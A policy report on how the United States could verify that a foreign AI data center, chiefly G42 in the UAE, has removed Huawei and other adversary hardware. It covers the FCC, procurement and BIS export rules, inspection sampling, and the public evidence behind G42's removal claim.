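# Verifying That a Foreign AI Data Center Has Removed Adversary Hardware

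## What does a claim to have removed adversary hardware cover?

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and an operator may need US government permission to install them in a data center abroad. Sometimes that permission depends partly on the other equipment in the building. The operator then makes a removal claim, which states that it has taken out all adversary hardware and that none of it will return. Adversary hardware is equipment from companies that the US government treats as a security threat, above all Huawei. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, made the best-known removal claim.

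Checking a removal claim requires knowing what it covers, and a phrase such as "Huawei equipment" can be read in several ways. It might mean only Huawei-branded devices, or it might also include Huawei chips inside other companies' devices. Some American officials and think tanks would like to count even parts from any other Chinese company.

### What an AI data center contains

The AI chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks, which are steel cabinets about two meters tall. Each server also holds ordinary processors, memory modules, solid-state drives and network cards. Nearly every server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators restart the machine, read its temperature or reinstall its software remotely. It keeps running while the rest of the server is off.

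Switches pass data between the servers, and routers connect the site to the outside world. Most of the longer links are optical fiber, with a plug-in part called a transceiver at each end that turns electrical signals into light and back. AI sites need huge numbers of transceivers because operators have to join many AI chips and servers into something that works like a single large system, as the Korean reporter Kwon (2026) explains in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*.

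A search for adversary hardware that stops at the network switches would miss a good deal of equipment that visitors tend not to think of as computing. This includes storage arrays, the batteries and inverters that keep the site running through a power cut, the controllers for pumps and chillers, and the cameras and badge readers at the doors. Most of these also have processors and a network connection, and Huawei has sold products in nearly all of these categories.

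### Why a government would want a rival's equipment out

In an order it adopted on July 22, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, argued that a chipmaker could build in hidden functions that copy, alter or reroute data, or disable the equipment. Firewalls and antivirus software mostly do not look for flaws in chips. Software patches often cannot fix such flaws, and the hidden functions could lie dormant for years before anyone triggered them.

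Ordinary maintenance also gives a supplier access. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that campaigns for tighter limits on Chinese technology, told the FCC that older equipment from banned companies still sends data to its makers and receives their updates to its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. In an AI data center, the exposed data could include customers' files and the AI models. The government that must approve the chip export may worry about the supplier relationship as much as the hardware, because an operator with a Huawei support contract has Huawei engineers visiting the site and depends on Huawei for spare parts.

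Most of this is reasoning about what a hostile supplier could do. The FCC pointed to cyberattacks that wiped modems, but its example was a 2022 attack on satellite modems in Europe by someone other than the manufacturer. The FBI investigation that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited was also about capability, finding that Huawei equipment could disrupt communications for the US nuclear arsenal.

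Huawei denies that its equipment is a security risk, and has said for years that it does not put back doors in its products or spy for the Chinese government. It challenged the FCC in court and lost in 2021. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a draft of the July order, cites that ruling to show that the agency may consider national security, which is a separate question from whether any back door exists.

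The dispute matters less for verification than one might expect, because a government can make removal a condition without proving that a particular switch was used for spying. An inspector then has to look for the equipment rather than a back door, which is far easier as long as everyone agrees on which equipment counts.

### Which equipment counts

The United States identifies untrustworthy companies through several separate lists, and a company can be on one but not the others. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), written to keep such companies out of the agency's testing program, defines a "prohibited entity" using eight sources: the FCC's own Covered List, two lists from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, a forced-labor list, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, a Treasury list,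 the chipmakers named in a 2022 defense act, and Commerce's designated foreign adversaries. Four sets of rules matter most for data center hardware.

The Covered List began as a list of companies. It has included telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE since March 2021, along with equipment from the surveillance and radio makers Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera when used for certain security-related purposes. New models of listed equipment cannot get the FCC authorization they need to be sold in the United States, but equipment already in use can generally stay. The FCC's October 2025 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, gave the agency a way to stop further imports and sales of older models but did not affect their continued use.

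Since December 2025 the list has also included whole categories of product by place of manufacture. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, describes this as a move beyond specific high-risk suppliers. Foreign-made drones came first, then routers in March 2026, then power inverters and advanced robots in July. These entries are nearly useless for defining adversary hardware, because "foreign" means anywhere outside the United States, so an inverter from Germany counts the same as one from Shenzhen. The entries are also narrower than their names suggest. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out, in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, that the router entry concerns consumer devices for the home. The inverter entry, as the FCC (2026) revised it on August 20, covers only connected models that run in parallel with the electric grid, so the inverters in an ordinary backup power system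 seem to fall outside it.

The more important change for data centers came in the July 2026 order, which extended the company-based bans to parts. The FCC will no longer authorize a device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List if it would have refused the device had that company made it. The definition covers any physical part that uses digital techniques and runs on timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, which means practically every chip, and the FCC specifically mentions baseboard management controllers. It excludes cables, connectors, steel chassis, simple resistors and plain battery cells. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives October 13, 2026 as the order's effective date, although under the order's text the component ban starts 30 days after official publication. The ban affects only new authorizations.

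Section 889 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019 bars federal agencies from buying systems that depend on Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses such systems, even in work unrelated to the government. The contract clause that implements it, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), defines eight terms but doesn't say what makes a device "telecommunications equipment." Whether a Huawei storage array counts is therefore open to argument.

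The clause also has an exception for telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect user traffic or give any view into user data. A Huawei backup power unit handles no user traffic, so a contractor has a good case for keeping it. An operator could thus truthfully claim to have no equipment banned under section 889 while relying on a room full of Huawei power electronics. When a wireless industry group asked the FCC to put a similar limit on its component ban, the agency refused, arguing that a compromised part could cause power spikes or cut off communications without reading anyone's data.

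Section 889 also requires little proof. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already has about who made its equipment. The definition expressly excludes any need for an internal or external audit. The contractor then ticks "does" or "does not" on a form in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That may be acceptable for a domestic contractor that faces penalties under US law for a false statement, but it would be weak grounds for shipping AI chips to a foreign company.

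Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 covers chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Starting December 23, 2027, a proposed rule from the agencies that write federal purchasing regulations, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), would stop agencies from buying products that contain these chips. The rule would apply even to off-the-shelf goods and very small purchases, according to JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, and would again rely on certification after a reasonable inquiry. A client note from the law firm Wiley, *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, warns that some manufacturers may have to redesign their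 products to comply.

The Commerce Department has the widest powers. Its rules on foreign-adversary technology let it restrict transactions in information technology from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, which includes every company in China. But Commerce has to decide to use this power case by case or product by product. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reports that Commerce had been preparing restrictions on Chinese hardware for US data centers when the administration paused them ahead of a presidential visit to Beijing. Those restrictions were the closest thing to a definition of adversary hardware written for data centers. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) describes the removal of two senior officials from the responsible office a few weeks before the pause. By August,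 the lawyer Peter Jeydel was asking what purpose the office still served when the FCC was doing so much of this work (*How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*).

None of these rules requires a foreign data center to remove anything unless its operator sells to the US government. A government that approves the export and wants adversary hardware removed has to borrow one of these definitions or write its own into the export conditions, and what a removal claim covers depends heavily on which definition it chooses.

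### One rack, several answers

Suppose an operator has removed every Huawei-branded device and filled the hall with racks from a well-known American server company. The racks will still contain Chinese parts. The mix varies by model and production batch, but the parts below are all plausible.

| Part | Plausible Chinese source | Section 889 | FCC order of July 2026 | Section 5949 (from December 2027) |
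|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | A specialist such as Innolight | No | No, unless Huawei or another listed company made them | Only if they contain a chip from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC |
| Memory modules | CXMT | No | No | Yes |
| Solid-state drives | YMTC | No | No | Yes |
| Power-control chips on the server board | SMIC, working to another firm's design | No | No | Yes |
| Rack camera with a Huawei-designed processor | HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary | Arguable | Yes, for new models | Only if SMIC made the processor |
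| Cables, brackets, steel cabinet | Many companies | No | No | No |

Commerce could in principle cover nearly every row, but it would have to issue a prohibition first. Some parts are hard to classify. Two Hudson Institute scholars, whose comments the FCC quoted with approval, count printed circuit boards among the risky components. But a board with no chips on it is just wiring, and it would not be logic-bearing under the FCC's definition.

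In August, Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, and that Chinese firms made two thirds of the world's supply. By mid-September, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, and Kwon both reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided the curbs. The July order's definition is wide enough to include transceivers, but whether the component ban covers one depends on who made it. The ban covers a transceiver from Huawei but not one from Innolight, because Innolight is not on the August 2026 Covered List and the FCC had declined to ban parts simply because their maker is Chinese.

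### Brands and components

People can check compliance with a ban on brands. Huawei's name is on the front of the device, the model number is on the label, and both usually appear on the invoice. Section 889 relies on this by requiring a contractor that finds covered equipment to report the brand and model number within one business day. An inspector walking down the aisles with a list can check many racks in a day.

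Even at this level, it can be hard to tell which devices are covered. One company can sell a device under another's label, and the FCC clarified in 2025 what "produced by" means partly to stop that. Businesses also change hands. Huawei sold its main server business in 2021, and the buyer has continued it under the name xFusion, so two servers of closely related design can carry different names depending on the year. The Covered List extends to subsidiaries and affiliates, but the FCC warns that its published list of them is incomplete. A removal condition can avoid most of these problems by naming the companies, brands and product lines it covers.

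Components are harder to check. A server holds thousands of parts, many of them under heat sinks or soldered beneath other parts. The marking on a chip normally identifies the company that sold it, so a chip that SMIC made for a European design firm may carry only the European firm's name. Manufacturers also switch suppliers in the middle of a production run, so opening one server gives the inspector only limited information about the next. A data center operator making a removal claim is an end user, and the FCC wrote that end users "have no ability to inspect or audit" such components. The FCC used this as a reason to put the burden on device makers, who can demand lists of parts from their suppliers.

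Industry groups told the FCC that tracing the origin of parts would be unworkable. The agency reasonably rejected this, because its ban covers only parts from a handful of companies in new products, and component lists are already common practice. But it did not ban parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control, citing a thin record and the "enormous practical challenges" that commenters had described. Chinese firms supply two thirds of the world's transceivers, so if an operator promised a hall with no Chinese components, suppliers probably could not deliver it, and inspectors certainly could not confirm that the operator had kept its promise.

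A ban on logic-bearing parts from a few named companies falls between the two. An operator might meet it for new equipment with its suppliers' help, but the component records for servers installed five years ago may never have existed.

### Four statements in one

Once the definition is fixed, "we have removed it" still combines several separate statements:

1. The operator identified everything in the facility that the definition covers.
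2. It took all of that equipment out.
3. It destroyed the equipment, or sent it somewhere that the approving government accepts.
4. None of it has come back, and nothing else that the definition covers has come in.

Any of these statements can be false while the others are true. Identification depends on the baseline inventory, the operator's list of what was in the building before removal began. If staff left out a storage room or a batch of cameras, the claim will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly. The statement about removal depends on where the facility ends. If the operator moves a rack of Huawei switches to a sister site across the road, the switches have technically been removed, but a fiber link between the two sites defeats the purpose of removing them.

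Disposal matters because equipment in a warehouse can return to the data center. A government may also object to its sale to a third party, but that is a separate policy choice that the condition ought to state. Unlike the rest of the claim, the promise about the future can't be settled by an inspection on a single day. When cameras fail, technicians replace them with whatever is in stock, so a claim that was accurate when the chips shipped may later become inaccurate without anyone having lied.

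### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between correct and complete declarations, and the same distinction applies here. A declaration is correct if what the operator declared is true, and complete if the operator declared everything it should have. Suppose an operator declares 4,000 Huawei devices and says that it shredded them all, and an auditor matches all 4,000 serial numbers to the shredding company's records. If another 300 unlisted devices are running in a second hall, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

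Nearly all the paperwork an operator can offer supports only claims of correctness, because receipts, photographs and destruction certificates concern devices the operator has already admitted to having. Completeness, the claim that no other adversary hardware is there, is much harder to support. Finding one Huawei switch in a rack is enough to prove that adversary hardware is present, but an inspector can prove absence only by ruling out every place where a switch might be.

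Finding even one of a few adversary devices by random inspection can require examining much of a site. Suppose a site has N devices, of which k are adversary hardware, and an inspector examines n of them at random and identifies each correctly. The chance of missing all k is roughly (1 − n/N)^k. With 10,000 devices, 5 of them adversary hardware, an inspector who examines 1,000 will miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Cutting that risk to 5 percent requires examining about 4,500 devices, or 9,500 if only one is adversary hardware.

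Those figures are optimistic because they apply only when the inspector samples from everything on the site. If the inspector samples from the operator's own inventory, a device missing from that inventory can't be selected, however large the sample. Evidence that the inventory is complete has to come from another source, such as the supplier's sales records or a search of rooms the operator did not list.

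It is possible to prove that hardware is absent if the claim is narrow enough. Two people with a list can establish in an afternoon that a particular hall contained no Huawei-branded switches on a particular day, but they could not do the same for a claim that the company's data centers contain no adversary hardware. A government drafting a removal condition can make it easier to verify by naming the brands, buildings and dates, but the narrower condition gives no assurance about the chips inside the equipment that remains.

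## What must a foreign data center show before American AI chips are approved?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, decides which foreign data centers may receive advanced AI chips. A data center in Germany generally needs no license to buy them, while one in Saudi Arabia does. Since 2024, BIS has created or used several approval routes for operators in the more restricted countries, with very different requirements for the other equipment in the building. The strictest route required a plan to keep out everything made in China. The route G42 uses today has no requirements for other equipment, at least in its published text.

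### The validated end user program

Normally, an exporter applies for a license to ship particular goods to a particular buyer. In October 2024, BIS offered data centers an alternative with the rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. An operator could apply once to become a "validated end user" at specific sites, and suppliers could then ship chips there without a new license each time. The program excluded countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

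Applicants had to describe their ownership, customers, military ties, security arrangements and network design. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then judged the application. It also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology, so an operator needed that government to talk to the U.S. government. The rule does not specify whether those assurances should cover other hardware.

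The supply-chain plan matters most for a removal claim. In the rule's introduction, BIS called for a plan to ensure that no "prohibited technology" would enter the data center and that no "prohibited vendors" were in the supply chain, but it did not define "prohibited." The regulation itself, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, was more specific. Applicants had to explain how they would prevent "PRC-origin equipment" from entering and keep vendors from the People's Republic of China out of their supply chain. Read literally, that covers Innolight transceivers, CXMT memory and even a steel cabinet from Shenzhen, so few operators could honestly promise to exclude all of it.

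The plan also dealt more with incoming equipment than with equipment already in the building. The supplement did not call for a baseline inventory or proof of disposal. An operator with older Huawei switches would have had trouble saying that its supply chain included no Chinese vendor, especially if Huawei still serviced them, but the text did not expressly require the operator to remove them.

Once approved, an operator had to report to BIS every six months. The reports covered its current inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how the operator was using its computing power, and which customers were using it. But the inventory included only "eligible items", meaning goods the operator had received under the program, so an operator could list every Nvidia chip without disclosing a Huawei switch in the same data center.

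The operator also had to consent in writing to on-site reviews by US officials, who could check whether it was meeting the conditions of its approval. BIS would set those conditions in an individual letter. The examples in the October 2024 rule include security measures, bans on access by certain people, and limits on computing power for countries of concern. None of them concerns Chinese equipment, although BIS could have added that condition to any letter.

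Under another clause, which may be more useful for verification, BIS treats everything in an application as a continuing representation, and the operator must promptly report any material change. If an operator had promised a building free of Chinese equipment and a technician later installed a Huawei router, the operator would probably have to tell BIS. If it didn't, BIS could suspend or revoke the approval without showing that the original application was false. This gives the government some ability to enforce the promise that adversary hardware will not return, but only if someone detects the new equipment.

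### A narrower condition on suppliers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also rewrote the supplier conditions. The amended Supplement No. 8 asked for a plan "to limit" certain Chinese equipment rather than to keep all of it out. The details were in a new document, BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which required the operator to demonstrate that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on two groups of products:

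- advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment made by companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo
- equipment and services on the FCC's Covered List

This is much closer to a definition an inspector could use. It leaves out cables, cabinets and ordinary memory modules, and the phrase "has eliminated" covers equipment already in use as well as future purchases.

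The supplement does not define "dependencies," so an operator might argue that it doesn't depend on a Huawei switch it could replace tomorrow, or on a box of spares in a storeroom. The supplement also does not specify what evidence would settle the question. It required an accredited outside assessor to attest every year that the data center met a long list of federal security controls, but that attestation did not cover the supplier condition. It also called for verifiable procedures for disposing of the American chips at the end of their life, but not for disposing of Chinese equipment.

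BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement's legal status was uncertain, and Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to rule on it. The supplement was still in the printed regulations in August 2026.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, which most likely removed the narrower supplier condition. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rescission as covering "most of" the rule, but the surviving parts it names concern chip manufacturing and the reach of US controls over foreign-made products. The validated end user program dates from the earlier 2024 rule and probably survives. If its original wording was also restored,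 the current condition is the very broad one covering all equipment of Chinese origin.

It is unclear whether BIS has ever approved a data center through this program. The regulations include a public list of validated end users, but the list printed in October 2024 predates any data center approvals. Neither of the Gulf approvals described below mentions the program.

### The November 2025 approvals

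In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Nvidia's standard rack for these chips holds 72, so each company could fill nearly 500 racks.

The published terms are short. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance. It also says BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when the department announced its decision. The statement does not mention Huawei or any other supplier.

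There may still have been a removal condition. US law generally keeps export license details confidential, and G42 had already said publicly that it had removed its Huawei equipment. American officials could have made that statement a binding commitment, with a list of excluded companies and a right to inspect, or accepted it as background and written conditions only about guarding the new chips. The phrase "security and reporting requirements" fits either possibility.

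A confidential condition can bind G42 as firmly as a published one, but people outside the negotiations, including Congress, allied governments and other data center operators, cannot tell whether it covers only Huawei-branded devices or Huawei chips too, whether it applies to one hall or the whole company, or what BIS would accept as proof.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

A US rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 made it much easier for G42 to get advanced American AI chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, still requires a license for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of approved recipients. These are UAE government agencies, eight American technology companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud computing business Core42.

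The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS says otherwise. Under the rule, the two companies must "become U.S. companies" before then or apply to keep their status. The published text does not explain what becoming a US company involves. It sets no limit on how many chips they may receive in the meantime and no condition about removing hardware.

An unpublished agreement could still contain a removal condition. It might be among the requirements attached to the November 2025 approval, or in the technology deal that the two governments made in May 2025, which the rule cites as its basis. Neither is a sure safeguard for new deliveries. License conditions normally apply to goods shipped under that license, so chips that G42 has bought since July without a license may not be subject to the November conditions. An agreement between governments might bind the UAE without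 giving BIS a direct claim against G42.

The exemption also reduces US leverage somewhat. BIS can withhold a license until the operator answers questions about its equipment, but when shipments don't need a license, BIS has to start the inquiry itself and threaten to revoke the exemption. The April 2027 deadline restores some of that leverage, because the companies may need a new decision. Under the same rule, though, the Secretary of Commerce has only 30 days to decide on a new application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. That is enough time to read an existing auditor's report, but probably not to commission one.

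### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

The newest rule addresses a different concern, that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad from chips they could not buy. From 2009 until November 2026, BIS held that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The controls therefore did not stop a data center in Malaysia from serving a Chinese customer.

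BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the exporter knows the site will give "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed that export rules use, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Sites already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. It also requires a license for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

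The rule concerns a data center's customers, and BIS's summary of it contains no condition on other equipment in the building. An operator could use Huawei switches throughout its network and still satisfy the new control if it served only European banks. It would need a license if it rented enough computing power to a Chinese company, even if the building contained no Chinese equipment.

The new control does apply to G42, however. The July exemption left other end-use restrictions in place, and BIS made the control one of them. If G42 sold significant computing power to Chinese companies, it would need a license for the chips involved, even though it is on the approved list.

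The rule also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A removal condition could use the same boundary to catch an operator that moves its Huawei switches to a sister site but keeps running the two sites as one system.

### Who can check

Three parties could look inside a foreign data center for the US government: BIS itself, the company selling the chips, and the host government.

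BIS posts export control officers abroad. According to the July rule, it has such a presence in the UAE, where it works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade and keep smuggling networks from diverting American goods. An officer checking for diversion looks at whether the chips are where they should be. To check a removal claim, an officer would have to look for other companies' equipment, including in rooms that contain no American chips, and would need permission to enter those rooms and a list of what to look for.

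The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, gives some idea of how such checks work. According to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents carried out on-site checks with Singapore law enforcement. An operator with months of warning could move many switches before inspectors arrived.

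Under the validated end user program, the exporter must obtain the operator's written certification before the first shipment and keep the records. Under the November rule, it is also expected to investigate who a data center's customers are. The exporter can refuse to sell, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the exporter's engineers may see the inside of the hall during installation. But neither set of duties includes searching for a competitor's equipment, and a company that stands to sell 35,000 chips has little reason to search voluntarily.

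A host government can get access that BIS cannot, because it can use its own police powers, demand customs records and punish an operator for lying to it. The value of its assurances depends on how independent it is of the operator. The UAE government has close ties to G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, has also served as the country's national security adviser. An Emirati assurance about G42 would therefore add less independent evidence than a German assurance about an unrelated private company.

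Even with full access, a proper search takes a lot of labor. At five minutes a device, two inspectors would need almost five weeks for the random search of 4,500 devices described earlier, longer than the 30 days that the UAE rule allows for a decision. When BIS started the validated end user program, it expected only about ten applications, so it might have managed a search on that scale at each site. Neither the program's rules nor the published Gulf approvals commit BIS to a set number of visits.

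## What evidence was there that G42 had removed its Huawei equipment?

Almost all the public evidence that G42 removed its Huawei equipment consists of statements by G42, its investor Microsoft, and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Together, these statements are fairly good evidence that G42 removed a lot of Chinese hardware, but poor evidence that it removed all of it.

### From Huawei customer to Microsoft partner

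*'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei used to supply G42 with servers and other data center equipment. How much it supplied is not public. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed a New York Times report that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut ties with Huawei. White House officials had reportedly raised concerns about G42 with its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, that June, according to The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East.

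In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei. This promise covered only purchases, so G42 could have kept it without removing any Huawei equipment it already had.

The promise to remove equipment seems to have come from the talks over Microsoft's investment. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including agreeing to remove Huawei equipment from its networks. Microsoft announced the $1.5 billion deal in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal included a binding security framework, which the companies developed in consultation with the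 US and UAE governments. The framework does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains the removal promise.

In September 2024, Semafor reported that the United States had already approved sales to G42 that year, including a sizable order of Nvidia's H100 chips. The much larger approval came in November 2025. The first chips under the two governments' 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a license. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies this change by the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology, and does not mention Huawei.

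### The scrapped hardware

The fullest public account is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It draws on a visit to the UAE in October 2024 and interviews with senior people at G42, Microsoft and the Emirati government. A G42 representative said the company was scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment. One representative also admitted that a sizable portion of the hardware had lost much of its value by the time G42 removed it.

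The figure covers all Chinese hardware, so Huawei's share is unknown. The admission about depreciation suggests that the figure reflects what G42 originally paid. Servers lose most of their value within about five years, and G42 might have retired many of these soon anyway. Scrapping them was therefore a smaller loss than the figure implies, which makes it easier to believe that G42 went through with it.

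If the $1.7 billion figure is roughly right, removing the equipment was a huge job. At an average of $10,000 and 20 kilograms per device, it would have involved 170,000 devices weighing 3,400 metric tons. Hauling away that much equipment normally produces trucking invoices and recyclers' receipts, and someone at G42 presumably added up a list to get the total. G42 therefore probably has records that would support its claim much better than the figure does.

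### Microsoft as a witness

Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42 facilities and watched people remove and discard Huawei equipment. This is the best evidence because it comes from people outside G42 who can recognize a Huawei server.

The evidence is still secondhand. The officials were describing what their colleagues had seen, and the CSIS paper includes no dates, locations or device counts. Microsoft was also not a neutral observer. It had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and held a seat on its board, and G42 and its data center company Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft in the UAE. Microsoft needed American export licenses to fill those sites with chips, and doubts in Washington about Huawei equipment could have delayed the licenses.

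Microsoft also had reason to want the equipment gone, because it planned to run its own cloud service in the new buildings. Misleading the US government would have put its licenses at risk, so it probably did not invent the visits. A more realistic worry is that its staff saw only a few halls, on days that G42 chose, and that nobody at Microsoft had much reason to ask about the others.

L'Orient Today reports that G42 used the same visits to prove that it had met American demands. Its source is CSIS, so the article does not independently confirm the CSIS account.

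### A tour and some unnamed sources

The CSIS researchers toured one data center, a 21-megawatt site that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Khazna reportedly had 24 centers in the UAE with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts, so the tour covered the equivalent of about 6 percent of that. A site built for Microsoft is also an unlikely place to find old Huawei servers. They went there to look at security controls, and wrote that they could not fully verify G42's broader claims about those either.

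The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the delegation, but it did not fund the research and had no say in the text. The paper is skeptical enough of G42 that this funding does not seem to have influenced it much. The bigger limitation is that a host decides what visitors see. The same limitation applies to a trip by think tank researchers in December 2025, which Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) discloses was sponsored by the UAE embassy.

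The most sweeping claims came from Semafor in September 2024. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that G42 had removed all parts with ties to China, even unplugged ones, from its older data centers and had built its new data centers using only hardware made by Western nations. The mention of unplugged parts is encouraging because it suggests that someone thought about storerooms and dead equipment as well as running servers.

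However, the claim about Western hardware cannot be literally true, because Nvidia's H100 chips are made in Taiwan and their memory comes largely from South Korea. The sources probably meant that the brands were Western, which is weak evidence about the parts inside. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) repeats the claim a year later but cites the outlet's own earlier reporting.

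### The missing records

There appears to be no public inventory of the removed equipment, list of serial numbers, disposal record or report of a US government inspection. G42 showed the CSIS researchers documents that list "conformity inspections" among its export license requirements, but their paper does not explain who carries out the inspections or what the inspectors check.

G42 also hired contractors that work for the US Defense Department to attack its data center defenses and find weaknesses. This was an outside check, but G42 was the client. Because the contractors were looking for ways to break in, they could have missed Huawei equipment, such as a switch in a storeroom.

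American officials may have based the approvals on much better evidence than is public. They negotiated with G42 for months, and US intelligence agencies may know what Huawei shipped to Abu Dhabi.

### How the evidence fits the four statements

The evidence for G42 is uneven across the four statements in a removal claim, which concern identification, removal, disposal and keeping the equipment out.

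There is almost no public evidence that G42 identified all the equipment it needed to remove. It is not even clear what G42 was looking for, since FDD describes a promise about Huawei equipment, the G42 representative spoke of Chinese hardware, and Semafor's sources spoke of any part with ties to China. The difference matters for servers made by xFusion, which took over Huawei's main server business. G42 was an investor in xFusion until November 2023, so it may well have owned some xFusion servers, which a search for Huawei's name would have missed.

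Another gap is that G42 may not own all the equipment in the data centers. Khazna leases data center space, and tenants of such companies often bring their own equipment. Telecom carriers also install their own routers in the buildings they connect. G42 could therefore truthfully say that it had removed all *its* Huawei equipment while a tenant's Huawei storage array was still running in the same building.

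The second statement has the most support, because Microsoft's staff saw the removal happening and Semafor's sources also described it, though the two accounts aren't independent if those sources worked for Microsoft. But seeing workers carry out some Huawei servers doesn't prove that G42 removed the rest of its Huawei equipment.

The only evidence about disposal is the words "scrapping" and "discarded." Either could mean that a recycler shredded the equipment or that a dealer bought it and resold it. G42 did have witnesses for part of the work, unlike Iraq, which destroyed weapons in 1991 before UN inspectors could count them.

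The last statement becomes less reliable with time, because the Microsoft visits took place no later than October 2024. G42 promised to stop buying from Huawei and has a strong incentive to keep that promise while it depends on American chips. But no one outside the company has publicly reported checking the older halls since those visits.

### Reasons to doubt G42's word

A company's record matters when the evidence is mostly its own statements. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and other blacklisted companies. SpaceWar reported G42's response that it "categorically denies" the committee's allegations. The National (2024) quoted the company as saying that its strategy since 2022 had been "not to engage with Chinese companies" in advanced technologies.

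That is hard to reconcile with what G42 was doing in 2023. In March it partnered with the Chinese genomics company BGI on a national genome program, according to The Washington Institute. It held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, until November, and in December it was still promising to phase out purchases from Huawei. A reader of the January statement would have thought the break was already complete, though G42 might argue that a strategy takes time to carry out.

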